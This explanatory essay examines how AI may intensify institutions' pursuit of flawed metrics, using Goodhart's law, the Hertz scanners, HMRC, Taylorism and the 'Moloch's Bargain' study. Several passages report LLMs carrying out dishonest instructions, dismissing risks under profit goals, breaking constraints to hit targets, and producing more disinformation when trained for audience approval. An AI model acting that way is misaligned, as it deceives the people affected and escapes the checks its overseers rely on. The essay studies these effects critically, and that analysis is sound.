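# How AI amplifies optimization pressure within existing institutions

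## What does it mean to say that AI makes institutions optimize harder?

Firms and public agencies use numbers such as profit, debts recovered, claims processed or hours users spend on a site to guide their decisions. These numbers only partly match what customers, citizens or even owners want from the organisation. Several writers in AI safety, law and economics argue that artificial intelligence (AI) lets organisations push these numbers further than human staff could, and that this hurts people where the number doesn't match the organisation's purpose. Their critics answer that AI also makes organisations easier to monitor and correct.

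Car rental is a small example. In autumn 2024 the American company Hertz began installing AI scanners that compare a car before and after a rental and flag new damage. The supplier, UVeye, reportedly advertised that the scanners detected five times more damage than manual checks and raised the value of damage "captured" sixfold. In a letter to Hertz's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2025) described a customer charged $195, of which $80 was for the repair and the rest was fees, for a dent that neither the customer nor a Hertz employee had noticed. Some rival companies reportedly have staff check flagged damage before billing. According to the House Oversight Committee (2025), Hertz was apparently the only rental company in the country that billed without that step. Hertz says the scans make rentals faster and more transparent, and it has a point, because a bill for a real dent is not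 unjust merely because a busy employee would have missed it.

### The terms

An institution here is a lasting organisation with roles and rules, mainly a firm or a public agency. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to include the rule of law and the free press, though it also treats authority, roles and rules as central. A metric is a number that an institution uses to judge its own performance. A proxy is a metric that stands in for something valued but harder to measure. For example, "damage captured" is a proxy for the losses that careless renters cause.

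Optimization pressure is how thoroughly an institution searches for, and acts on, whatever raises its metric. An institution whose inspector spots ten scratches and that bills for two exerts less pressure than one that finds fifty with a scanner and bills for them all.

An institution can optimize without having a mind. Managers who raise the target number win promotion, head office sends money to the branches that hit their targets, and competitors that ignore the number may go out of business. A harsh practice that raises the number therefore survives even if nobody in the institution wanted it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes markets, bureaucracies and AI models as systems without real intentions that reduce a complicated world to workable summaries. It draws on Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the study of administration, who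 held that people in organisations mostly "satisfice", meaning that they settle for a good enough option and stop looking. The claim is that AI moves institutions away from this baseline of satisficing and closer to actual optimization.

### The argument in premises

1. Institutions already pursue proxies, and in places these diverge from what people want.
2. People inside and outside institutions have limited how hard they pursue them. Staff have discretion, meaning room to decide how a rule applies to a case, and delay, cost, refusal and argument all add friction.
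3. AI lowers the cost of searching for ways to raise a metric, of fitting them to each individual, and of carrying them out.
4. AI also replaces many of the people who used to hesitate.
5. So the gap between metric and goal grows.

The conclusion depends partly on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target, and on Campbell's law, which adds that people corrupt the indicators on which decisions depend. Where a metric tracks its goal closely, pursuing it harder delivers more of the goal, as when a water company puts more effort into finding leaks. On this argument, damage should therefore occur where the metric tracks its goal poorly and someone other than the institution bears the consequences.

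Few people dispute that institutions chase proxies or that human beings slow them down. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a research agenda for aligning AI and institutions together, describes the fact that companies and countries still need people as a brake on them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI pushes the marginal cost of "measurable execution" towards zero. Work that nobody can measure does not get cheaper to verify in the same way. The paper also cites a 2025 result by Wu that when a regulator turns a broad aim into a specific test, such as a crash test with a standard dummy, firms without strong internal alignment overwhelmingly optimize for the test.

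The premise that AI replaces people who hesitate has the most direct experimental support. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid volunteers according to the die rolls they reported. When people reported for themselves, 95% were honest. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were. The researchers then had people write plain instructions for human agents and for large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, read, reason and act through software. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, whose researchers led the work, humans carried out fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time and LLMs 93%. In a tax-reporting game, the rates were 26% for humans and 61% for LLMs.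 Many of the human agents refused even though they stood to earn a bonus by complying.

However, people who gave instructions in plain language did not clearly request more cheating from machines than from humans, so the extra temptation seems to come from vague controls like the dial. The models, GPT-4 and its contemporaries, are also now old, and even with them, adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instruction sharply reduced compliance with requests to cheat.

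*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) had eight LLMs review documents from a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning sign and an in-house expert's reassurance. For example, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters but stayed below the reporting threshold. In some trials, the instructions also told the model that its primary objective was to maximise profitability. This raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to alert the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. A safety objective produced no such shift. Under the profit instruction, three of the eight models barely changed how often they dismissed the risk, which suggests that developers can train the tendency out.

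The experiment compared models with and without the profit instruction but never gave the same instruction to human analysts, who might well have responded the same way. It shows that an institution's stated objective can influence thousands of small judgements, but not whether it influences them more than it did when human staff made them.

The way an institution phrases its demand also seems to matter. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, LLM agents told only to maximise income engaged in no misconduct and never messaged their rival. To study integrity under pressure, the experimenters had to add a hard target and a threat of replacement. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) covers 40 scenarios built around such targets. Models that broke legal, ethical or safety constraints to hit them often rated their own conduct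 as unethical afterwards, whereas a human employee with the same opinion might have objected before acting.

### The version in *Gradual Disempowerment*

The best-known statement of the argument sits inside a much larger one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human preferences fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees it.
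2. People keep them that way by deliberate acts such as voting and consumer choice, and also because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate it in others, as when a company turns wealth into favourable regulation.
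6. If many of them drift together, humans could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes at all, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The fourth claim, about existing rewards, summarizes the previous section's argument. A later conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, likewise argues in its abstract that AI may amplify existing misalignments by "optimizing these systems more powerfully". The idea predates both papers. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning would increase our ability to "get what we can measure".

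The claim that AI makes institutions optimize harder is also modest. It requires only a bad incentive and a better tool for following it, not AI with its own goals or a collapse in human employment. The conclusion that humans lose influence altogether requires much more. AI would have to become a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. Governments would have to stop needing their citizens, much as some oil-funded states need their taxpayers less. Laws, markets and public opinion would have to fail to restrain one another, and people would have to be unable to coordinate a reversal. A reader can accept that AI will make insurers more efficient at refusing claims and still reject all of these further steps, which even many examples of badly behaved insurers would not establish.

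### The case on the other side

AI makes reading, writing and searching easier for anyone who does them for a living, including regulators, judges and journalists. A customer can use an LLM to quickly draft an appeal that used to take a weekend. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes intermediaries that would bargain for thousands of people at once and pay the supplier of an AI assistant according to how much the assistant benefited those people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests.

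Institutions may also have selfish reasons to let people make decisions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* draws on work by Athey and colleagues (2020), who found that employees put less effort into gathering information when an AI usually makes the decision. A firm that values the information its staff gather may do better to let them decide, even when the AI predicts more accurately.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance, conflict and changes of mind. In these scenarios, society therefore slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The charge is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who raise the objection that systems check one another and spend a whole section answering it. But their answer mostly shows that checks can fail. How often they fail is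 an empirical question, and Jedlička is right to want more historical evidence on it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay raises a different objection. Optimization needs a number, and much of government consists of choosing between aims that share no common scale. The Work Projects Administration, a US job-creation agency of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against immediate help for the unemployed, and no algorithm could have settled that. AI also doesn't simply carry out orders from the top, since junior officials can learn to feed it flattering documents just as they once manipulated statistics. The argument that AI makes institutions optimize harder therefore applies most strongly where an institution already lets one number stand for its purpose.

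The optimistic case tends to overlook who sets the terms of the contest. Blumenthal described a Hertz customer who got nowhere with a chatbot, wrote to the company, and learned that a reply could take ten business days, while the discount for paying promptly expired after seven. Writing the complaint faster would not have helped, because Hertz set both the reply time and the discount deadline. The incentives are also lopsided. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of LLMs competing for audiences, points out that a company that deploys a more persuasive system keeps the gains, while the public typically bears the harms.

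### Evidence that would tell the two apart

Three questions apply to each case in later sections. Does the metric improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse? How does the automated version compare with people doing the same job under the same rules? How quickly does someone correct mistakes?

A British case involving data matching rather than AI shows how the tests work and how easily they mislead. The tax authority, HMRC, used travel records to find people who had left the country but still claimed Child Benefit. The scheme did well by its own metric. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) estimates a return of 14 to 1, where the government usually expects at least 3 to 1. Gross savings were an estimated £60 million from 23,794 enquiries, against an initial assumption of £128 million for the year. But a report on savings alone would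 not have shown that HMRC also suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

When HMRC expanded the scheme after a pilot, it left out a check for continuing UK employment on around 23,500 enquiries, "in order to streamline the process", as a minister told the UK Parliament (2025). The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* put the error rate at 63%, up from 46% in the pilot, but a minister replied that the two figures were not comparable because HMRC had handled the cases differently. Managers removed the check without AI prompting them, so anyone who blames AI for a similar failure has to show what it added to the decision. Blumenthal asked Hertz for the right sort of evidence: the accuracy of the scanners, the accuracy of employees, and the number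 of claims in which an employee had seen no damage.

HMRC responded fairly quickly, beginning to improve the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging. The rental industry was slower. Romjue (2026), in *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments*, reports that the industry held its first open discussion of the scanners at a trade show in May 2026, about a year after the public outcry began.

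Faster correction may not reduce the harm, though, if errors also come faster. The number of people harmed is roughly the number of cases handled per week, times the share decided wrongly, times the weeks until someone intervenes. Suppose AI multiplies an agency's caseload by ten while better-equipped overseers cut the delay in half. If the error rate stayed the same, five times as many people would be harmed. The error rate would have to fall to a fifth of what it was to keep the number of people harmed from rising.

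## Why can pursuing a measure harder make results worse?

In the mid-1970s a psychologist and an economist each noticed that measures become less reliable when people use them to guide decisions. The psychologist, Donald Campbell, studied how to tell whether social programmes work. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) warned that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the American count of enemy bodies in Vietnam.

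Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was describing a narrower problem in monetary policy. Central banks relied on steady relationships between the amount of money in circulation and the rest of the economy, and some had begun to target particular measures of money. The relationships then broke down. The oil shock of 1973–74 explained part of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces a recollection in which he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line".

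Later evidence supported the joke. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes Andersen's comparison of several developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure of money had a different relationship to the economy than the untargeted measures did. A general shock, such as a change in the oil price, would not easily explain this difference.

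Goodhart's remark is about a statistic that stops being informative, while Campbell's also covers damage to the activity it measures. Both apply to a school whose test scores no longer show what its pupils know, but only Campbell's covers the harm done when the school drops history to make room for test practice.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

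Most scores contain some luck. A company that promotes the salespeople with the best quarter picks good sellers, but it also picks people who had a lucky quarter, so the group will probably sell less in the next one. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart. It affects every inexact measure, but it is the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, recommends Bayesian statistics, which here means lowering a high score towards the average, by more when the score is noisier.

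In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds across the usual range breaks outside it. As a hospital's occupancy rises from 70% to 85%, it treats more patients, but near 100% it has no bed for the next emergency. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise, because a hospital that has never gone above 85% has no records of what happens there.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an institution acts on something that accompanies success without causing it. Suppose an agency's best offices keep tidy case notes because they have good managers. If head office orders every office to tidy its notes, the tidier notes won't improve the offices' decisions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an equivalent example from AI training. Longer answers may be better on average because they tend to be more informative, but learning to write at length doesn't make a model informative.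 An intervention can also change the relationship itself, as when a developer builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind.

Finally, people who know the metric can game it directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *adversarial* Goodhart. They include Campbell's law in this category, along with the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and residents bred them to collect it. *Scaling Laws* did not expect any gaming, because its 2022 models were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could manipulate a score.

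Manheim and Garrabrant argue that all these effects matter more as optimization becomes more powerful, so they consider them critical for AI. But more powerful optimization can mean searching through more options or shifting more effort to what the metric covers, and these have quite different consequences.

### Searching through more options

Suppose an institution must choose one of n options, such as job applicants or suppliers. Each option has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The institution sees only a score, the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution, and chooses the option with the highest score.

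The scores have a variance of 2, so the winning score is on average √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. Value and error contribute equally to the score, so on average half of the winner's score reflects value.

With 10 options, the winner scores 2.18 and is worth 1.09. With 1,000 options, it scores 4.58 and is worth 2.29. The chosen option is twice as good, but the gap between its score and its value has also more than doubled, so a manager who took the score literally will be more disappointed. Noise of this kind does no harm, and a manager can avoid the disappointment by halving every score.

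This reassuring result depends on errors never being very large. Suppose that one option in a thousand also has a data-entry mistake that adds 100 points to its score. With 10 options this hardly matters, and the winner is worth about 1.08 on average. With 1,000 options, the pool has a 63% chance of containing at least one such mistake. When it does, an option with a mistake wins, whatever its merits. The winner's average value therefore drops to about 0.97, slightly less than with 10 options, even though the institution has searched a hundred times as many.

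El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to apply. An institution that uses AI to scan a million records instead of a hundred will therefore run into very large errors that a clerk would probably never have seen.

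### Moving effort to what counts

Fixed staff time creates a different problem. Suppose a team at a benefits agency has 100 hours a week. It spends m hours closing cases, which the agency counts, and u hours explaining decisions to claimants, which the agency does not count. Both tasks have diminishing returns, so we can model measured output as √m and total value as √m + √u.

| Hours on cases / explanations | Measured output | Total value |
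|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 80 / 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 95 / 5 | 9.75 | 11.98 |
| 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Moving from an even split to closing cases full time raises measured output by 41% but cuts total value by 29%. Unlike the noisy search, this does harm, even though the agency counts closed cases without error.

The harm is also concentrated in the last few hours moved. Moving the first 45 hours reduces the value by about 15%. Moving the last five raises measured output by less than 3% but destroys nearly as much value as moving the first 45 did. A team that pursues its target half-heartedly therefore does little damage, and an institution that settles for a good enough result will tend to stop somewhere in the middle of the table. The drift of effort towards what can be counted, called measurability bias, becomes much more harmful when a person or program pursues the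 target thoroughly.

Economists would recognise this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another whose actions may not serve the first party's interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a badly specified AI objective in the same terms, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects proxy failure in AI to a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In their multitask model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The model assumes that attention to one task leaves less for the others, that the employee dislikes risk, and that the employee will do some work even without a bonus. Under these assumptions, a bonus for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured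 task matters enough, the employer does best with a weak bonus or a flat salary.

In the benefits agency, an employee on a flat salary who divides the week evenly has an output of 14.14, while one who pursues a large bonus for closed cases has an output of 10. But the flat salary works only because people have other reasons to do unmeasured work well, such as professional pride. A scheduling program that maximizes closed cases will assign no hours to explanations unless someone includes them in its objective.

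### When harm is guaranteed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) generalize the example in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum it cannot fall below. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as it can.

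If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor, because as long as one remains above its floor, the machine can raise the proxy further by cutting that attribute and spending the freed resources on a measured one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the damage has no limit. Let U(s) be the value of a state of the world s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow it. For every level x, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ x must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximizing the proxy eventually drives value below any chosen level. In their toy model of a content-recommendation system with four attributes, value ends up below where it started whichever two attributes the proxy covers.

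How low the value can fall matters a lot in practice. The benefits team cannot spend fewer than zero hours on explanations, so its value stops falling at 10. A chemical plant that neglects safety can lose much more.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too. Compactness also doesn't guarantee harm, because the lowest possible value may be high enough to prevent it. For example, a second benefits team might waste 80 of its 100 hours and spend 10 on each of its two tasks, for a total value of 6.3. If a manager forces the team to close cases for all 100 hours, value rises to 10, even though nobody explains anything to claimants any more.

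Neth proposes a condition, called Actual Balance, under which maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. It holds if some attribute the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. The well-run team meets this condition because it already produces 14.14 and can never get above 10 without explanations. The wasteful team doesn't meet it. Maximizing a proxy is therefore most dangerous to institutions that already do a decent job on the things they don't measure, and it may improve those that were failing at everything.

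A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best achievable states keep some omitted attribute above its floor. Under this condition, fully maximizing the measure does not reach the best outcome, but it might still improve on the present one, as it does for the wasteful team.

These results describe where the process ends, not how fast it gets there. Neth notes that a proxy can work well in the short run, and that the true score in the *Scaling Laws* experiments similarly rose before it fell.

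An institution can therefore try to revise its measure before results get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that value keeps improving if a person regularly switches the measure to whichever attributes would currently add the most value if increased slightly, provided that the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly between revisions. Similarly, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that businesses sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more.

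Neth objects that switching proxies in this way requires measuring every attribute, when the proxy was used because they were hard to measure. A more modest remedy is to stop when things are visibly getting worse, though Neth concedes that legal or institutional reasons may prevent an institution from stopping. AI puts the most strain on the limit on speed. An annual review may be frequent enough for an office of clerks but far too rare for software that reassigns their work every night.

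### The measurability gap

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu apply this concern to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Their "measurability gap" is the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check.

For example, an AI system might draft 10,000 benefit decisions overnight. The agency can confirm with little effort that each letter contains a reason, a legal reference and a date. Checking whether the reason is good might take a caseworker an hour per letter, or about five years of full-time work for all 10,000. In the meantime, the agency's figures would look excellent. The economists use the term "counterfeit utility" for output that satisfies the proxy but violates what people wanted. They argue that firms will find it profitable to deploy such systems unchecked because others bear much of the risk.

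They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn judgement by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work trains fewer experts. Existing experts also turn their knowledge into training data for the AI systems that replace them.

This is a theoretical model, not a measurement of an actual gap. In the model, the gap widens because the cost of automation falls exponentially while checking still depends on human time. If better tools reduced the cost of checking at a similar rate, the gap could stay the same or narrow, and the economists mainly recommend investing in such tools.

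### An experiment with competing language models

*Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, tests whether training AI to win over an audience makes it less honest. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a name for races to the bottom.

El and Zou had two small open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Each simulated person had a short biography, and the published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

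El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience members' comments on both versions. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained counterpart on 1,024 new items per task. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference.

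| Task | Model | Win rate after rejection fine-tuning | Win rate after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of bad content. The next table gives the share that it flagged.

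| Flagged content | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populism (elections) | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
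| Disinformation (elections) | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation (social media) | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The flagged share rose for both models in four of the five categories. In the fifth, disinformation on social media, it nearly tripled for Qwen but fell by more than a quarter for Llama. Llama also became more popular with the audience, so a model can gain popularity while making fewer things up.

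The abstract makes the results sound more dramatic than the underlying figures do. It reports, for instance, that a 7.5% engagement boost came with 188.6% more disinformation. The boost is a win rate of 57.5%, and disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. "Disinformation" also includes any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. In one example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 where the article had reported at least 78.

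Some of the abstract's pairs also combine results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama with text feedback. In the run with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism are Qwen's. Correct pairing does not always weaken the result, since Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%. The social media figures all come from one run. The paper's listing for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has the same pairs.

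El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly, so the effects on these two behaviors seem to depend on the audience.

The researchers also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This closely matches the simulation and shows that the persuasive gain was not limited to simulated shoppers. But participants saw only the pitches, and the researchers did not test whether participants would have punished a false claim after discovering it.

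The experiment supports a modest version of the argument. Training on audience approval alone made false or inflammatory content somewhat more common in most settings, despite instructions to stay truthful. Each training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor. El and Zou trained each model for only one pass through the data, so they did not show whether the harm keeps growing under more pressure, as the theory would predict.

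### Can AI repair the measure instead?

All of this assumes that the metric stays as poor as it was, but AI might improve it. An agency that used to count closed cases because it could count nothing else can now have an LLM grade how well each letter explains the decision. Catalini and colleagues agree that AI expands what institutions can measure by turning unstructured events into usable data.

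In the benefits example, even a badly underweighted measure of the neglected task recovers most of the lost value. Suppose the agency adds a grade for explanations to its target but gives it only half the weight it deserves, so that the team maximizes √m + ½√u. The team's best plan is then to spend 80 hours on cases and 20 on explanations. The total value is 13.42, which is 5% below the best possible result, compared with 29% below under the old target.

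Neth's framework defines the "ideal proxy loss" as the best achievable value minus the value that results from maximizing the proxy. In the benefits example, this loss is 4.14. Under the framework, an institution should pursue the true goal if identifying and measuring it costs less than the loss. AI lowers that cost, so more institutions should find the true goal worth pursuing.

But the calculation works only if the grade rises when explanations improve. If the grading model also rewards courteous closing paragraphs, a letter-writing system that optimizes for the grade will produce them. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence because the two systems may share blind spots. Neth acknowledges that adding more measures helps, but something important may still be missing from all of them.

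*Moloch's Bargain* offers some evidence for both views. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgements on 100 examples and found that the two mostly agreed, though GPT-4o missed several cases of unsafe encouragement. An automated measure of misrepresentation was therefore available, and El and Zou suggest using such checks during training, while cautioning that no individual check will catch everything. But a seller who profits from exaggeration has little reason to use them. AI is most likely to repair the measure where the institution itself is harmed by what the measure misses, as a manufacturer is when hidden defects lead to warranty claims, and where people regularly compare the AI's grades with their own judgement of a random sample.

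## What happened when earlier institutions were run by numbers?

Long before AI, managers and generals tried to run large organisations by detailed measurement. Some of these attempts worked very well, so measurement alone can't explain why others failed.

### Taylor's stopwatch

In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor recalled that when he joined the Midvale Steel Company in 1878, the workmen ran the machine shop. They had agreed how fast each job should go, and kept to about a third of what Taylor considered a good day's work. The company paid piece rates, a fixed sum per item, and Taylor admitted to friends in the shop that in their place he would hold back too, because producing more would only mean working harder for the same wages.

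Taylor also estimated that the men under him had ten times his own knowledge and skill. His system, scientific management, moved that knowledge to the managers. In what Taylor called time study, an observer with a stopwatch timed each element of a job. Managers then took over the planning from the workers. They worked out the best method and gave each worker written instructions, usually a day ahead, stating what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take. A worker who met the target earned 30% to 100% extra.

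Taylor's most famous example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where about 75 men loaded iron bars called pigs, each weighing 92 pounds, onto railway cars. They averaged 12½ tons a day each. Taylor decided that a first-class man should load 47½, which is more than 1,150 pigs. He picked a labourer he called Schmidt and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. A man with a watch then told Schmidt when to lift and when to rest. By Taylor's account, Schmidt hit the target that day and almost every day for three years. On these figures, output nearly quadrupled while pay rose by 61%. Excluding the supervisor's wages, the labour cost of loading a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9.

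Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, relied almost entirely on primary sources and concluded that Taylor's anecdote was wrong. According to ExplorePAHistory's *Henry Noll*, an account of the real Schmidt, Taylor based the target on a picked crew who worked as fast as they could for fourteen minutes one cool morning. He scaled their pace up to 75 tons a day, then took off 40% for rest and delays, which left 45 tons. He didn't explain why he chose 40%. When readers doubted his figure, he cited a law of fatigue that he said his experiments had revealed.

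Taylor had promised a pace at which a man could thrive for years, but an assistant wrote that most of the others "break down after two or three days". Taylor conceded that only one man in eight in the gang could manage it. He justified taking the planning away from labourers by claiming that a good pig-iron handler was too stupid to understand the science. But Noll could read and write, served in the volunteer fire brigade and was building his own house. The work does not seem to have harmed him. Years later an associate of Taylor's found him driving a team of horses, and a doctor pronounced him healthy.

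### The strike at Watertown

The US Army tried a gentler version at its arsenal in Watertown, Massachusetts. As Drury (1915) explains in *Scientific Management*, managers timed a job, allowed workers two-thirds more time than that, and paid half a minute's extra wages for every minute a worker saved. If a job was timed at 30 minutes, the worker was allowed 50. Finishing in 30 saved 20 minutes and earned 10 minutes' extra pay, a bonus of a third. Slow workers still received their normal day rate.

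General Crozier, the Army's Chief of Ordnance, compared about sixty jobs and found that workers produced two and a half times as much under the new system. At that rate, a job that used to take 75 minutes took 30. The arsenal paid 40 minutes' wages for it, so labour costs nearly halved.

In the summer of 1911, the foundry's whole workforce walked out when managers introduced the system there. Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action* describes how the walkout began when one worker refused to work against the stopwatch. The men returned within days, but the House of Representatives opened an inquiry. After months of hearings, its committee decided that such systems were too new for anyone to judge their effect on health and pay, and recommended no legislation.

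Drury found no evidence that scientific management injured workers, though much of his evidence came from people with a stake in the answer. Crozier reported that no man at Watertown admitted to failing health, but their employer was asking. The best independent evidence came from Edith Wyatt, a consumer campaigner who visited the homes of 30 women from a New Jersey cotton mill and found nearly all of them pleased with the system. But the mill's workforce had shrunk noticeably when the new tasks came in. The engineer responsible said those who left were idlers. Wyatt's interviews were with women who had stayed, so they could not show whether he was right.

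In March 1915 the House nevertheless pushed a reluctant Senate into banning the use of Army and Navy funds for stopwatch studies and bonuses. A later version, in the U.S. Congress' *An Act Making appropriations for fortifications and other works of defense* (1917), denied pay to any supervisor while timing an employee's work, and barred bonuses except for useful suggestions. The *Labor History Time Line for the Brooklyn Navy Yard* credits union pressure for the 1915 ban and describes it as outlawing scientific management. That goes too far, because managers could still standardise tools, plan the order of jobs and keep better track of stores. Drury thought some of these changes very profitable, and nobody objected to them. The stopwatch remained a grievance for decades. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 4839* (1949) proposed forbidding contracts for timing the jobs of Navy employees.

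Unlike Noll, the arsenal workers worked for a government and could take their complaint to its legislature. Even with that advantage, they waited more than three years for the ban.

### Convoys in the Second World War

Operations research, in which scientists studied how armed forces could fight better with what they already had, shows how well measurement can work. A British group under the physicist Patrick Blackett asked how large an Atlantic convoy should be. The Admiralty preferred small convoys, but past records showed that convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5% of them, while those averaging 54 had lost only 1.1%.

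Geometry explains much of the difference. If ships keep a fixed distance apart, the area of a convoy grows in proportion to the number of ships, n, but its perimeter grows only with √n. Suppose the navy merges two convoys of 40 ships, each with six escorts. The new perimeter is √2, or about 1.41, times as long as each old one, but it has twice as many escorts, so each escort has about 29% less to cover. The analysts also found that a U-boat attack sank about the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy. Five sinkings are 12.5% of a convoy of 40 but 6.25% of a convoy of 80. Large convoys were not much easier to find either, so the Admiralty changed its policy in 1943.

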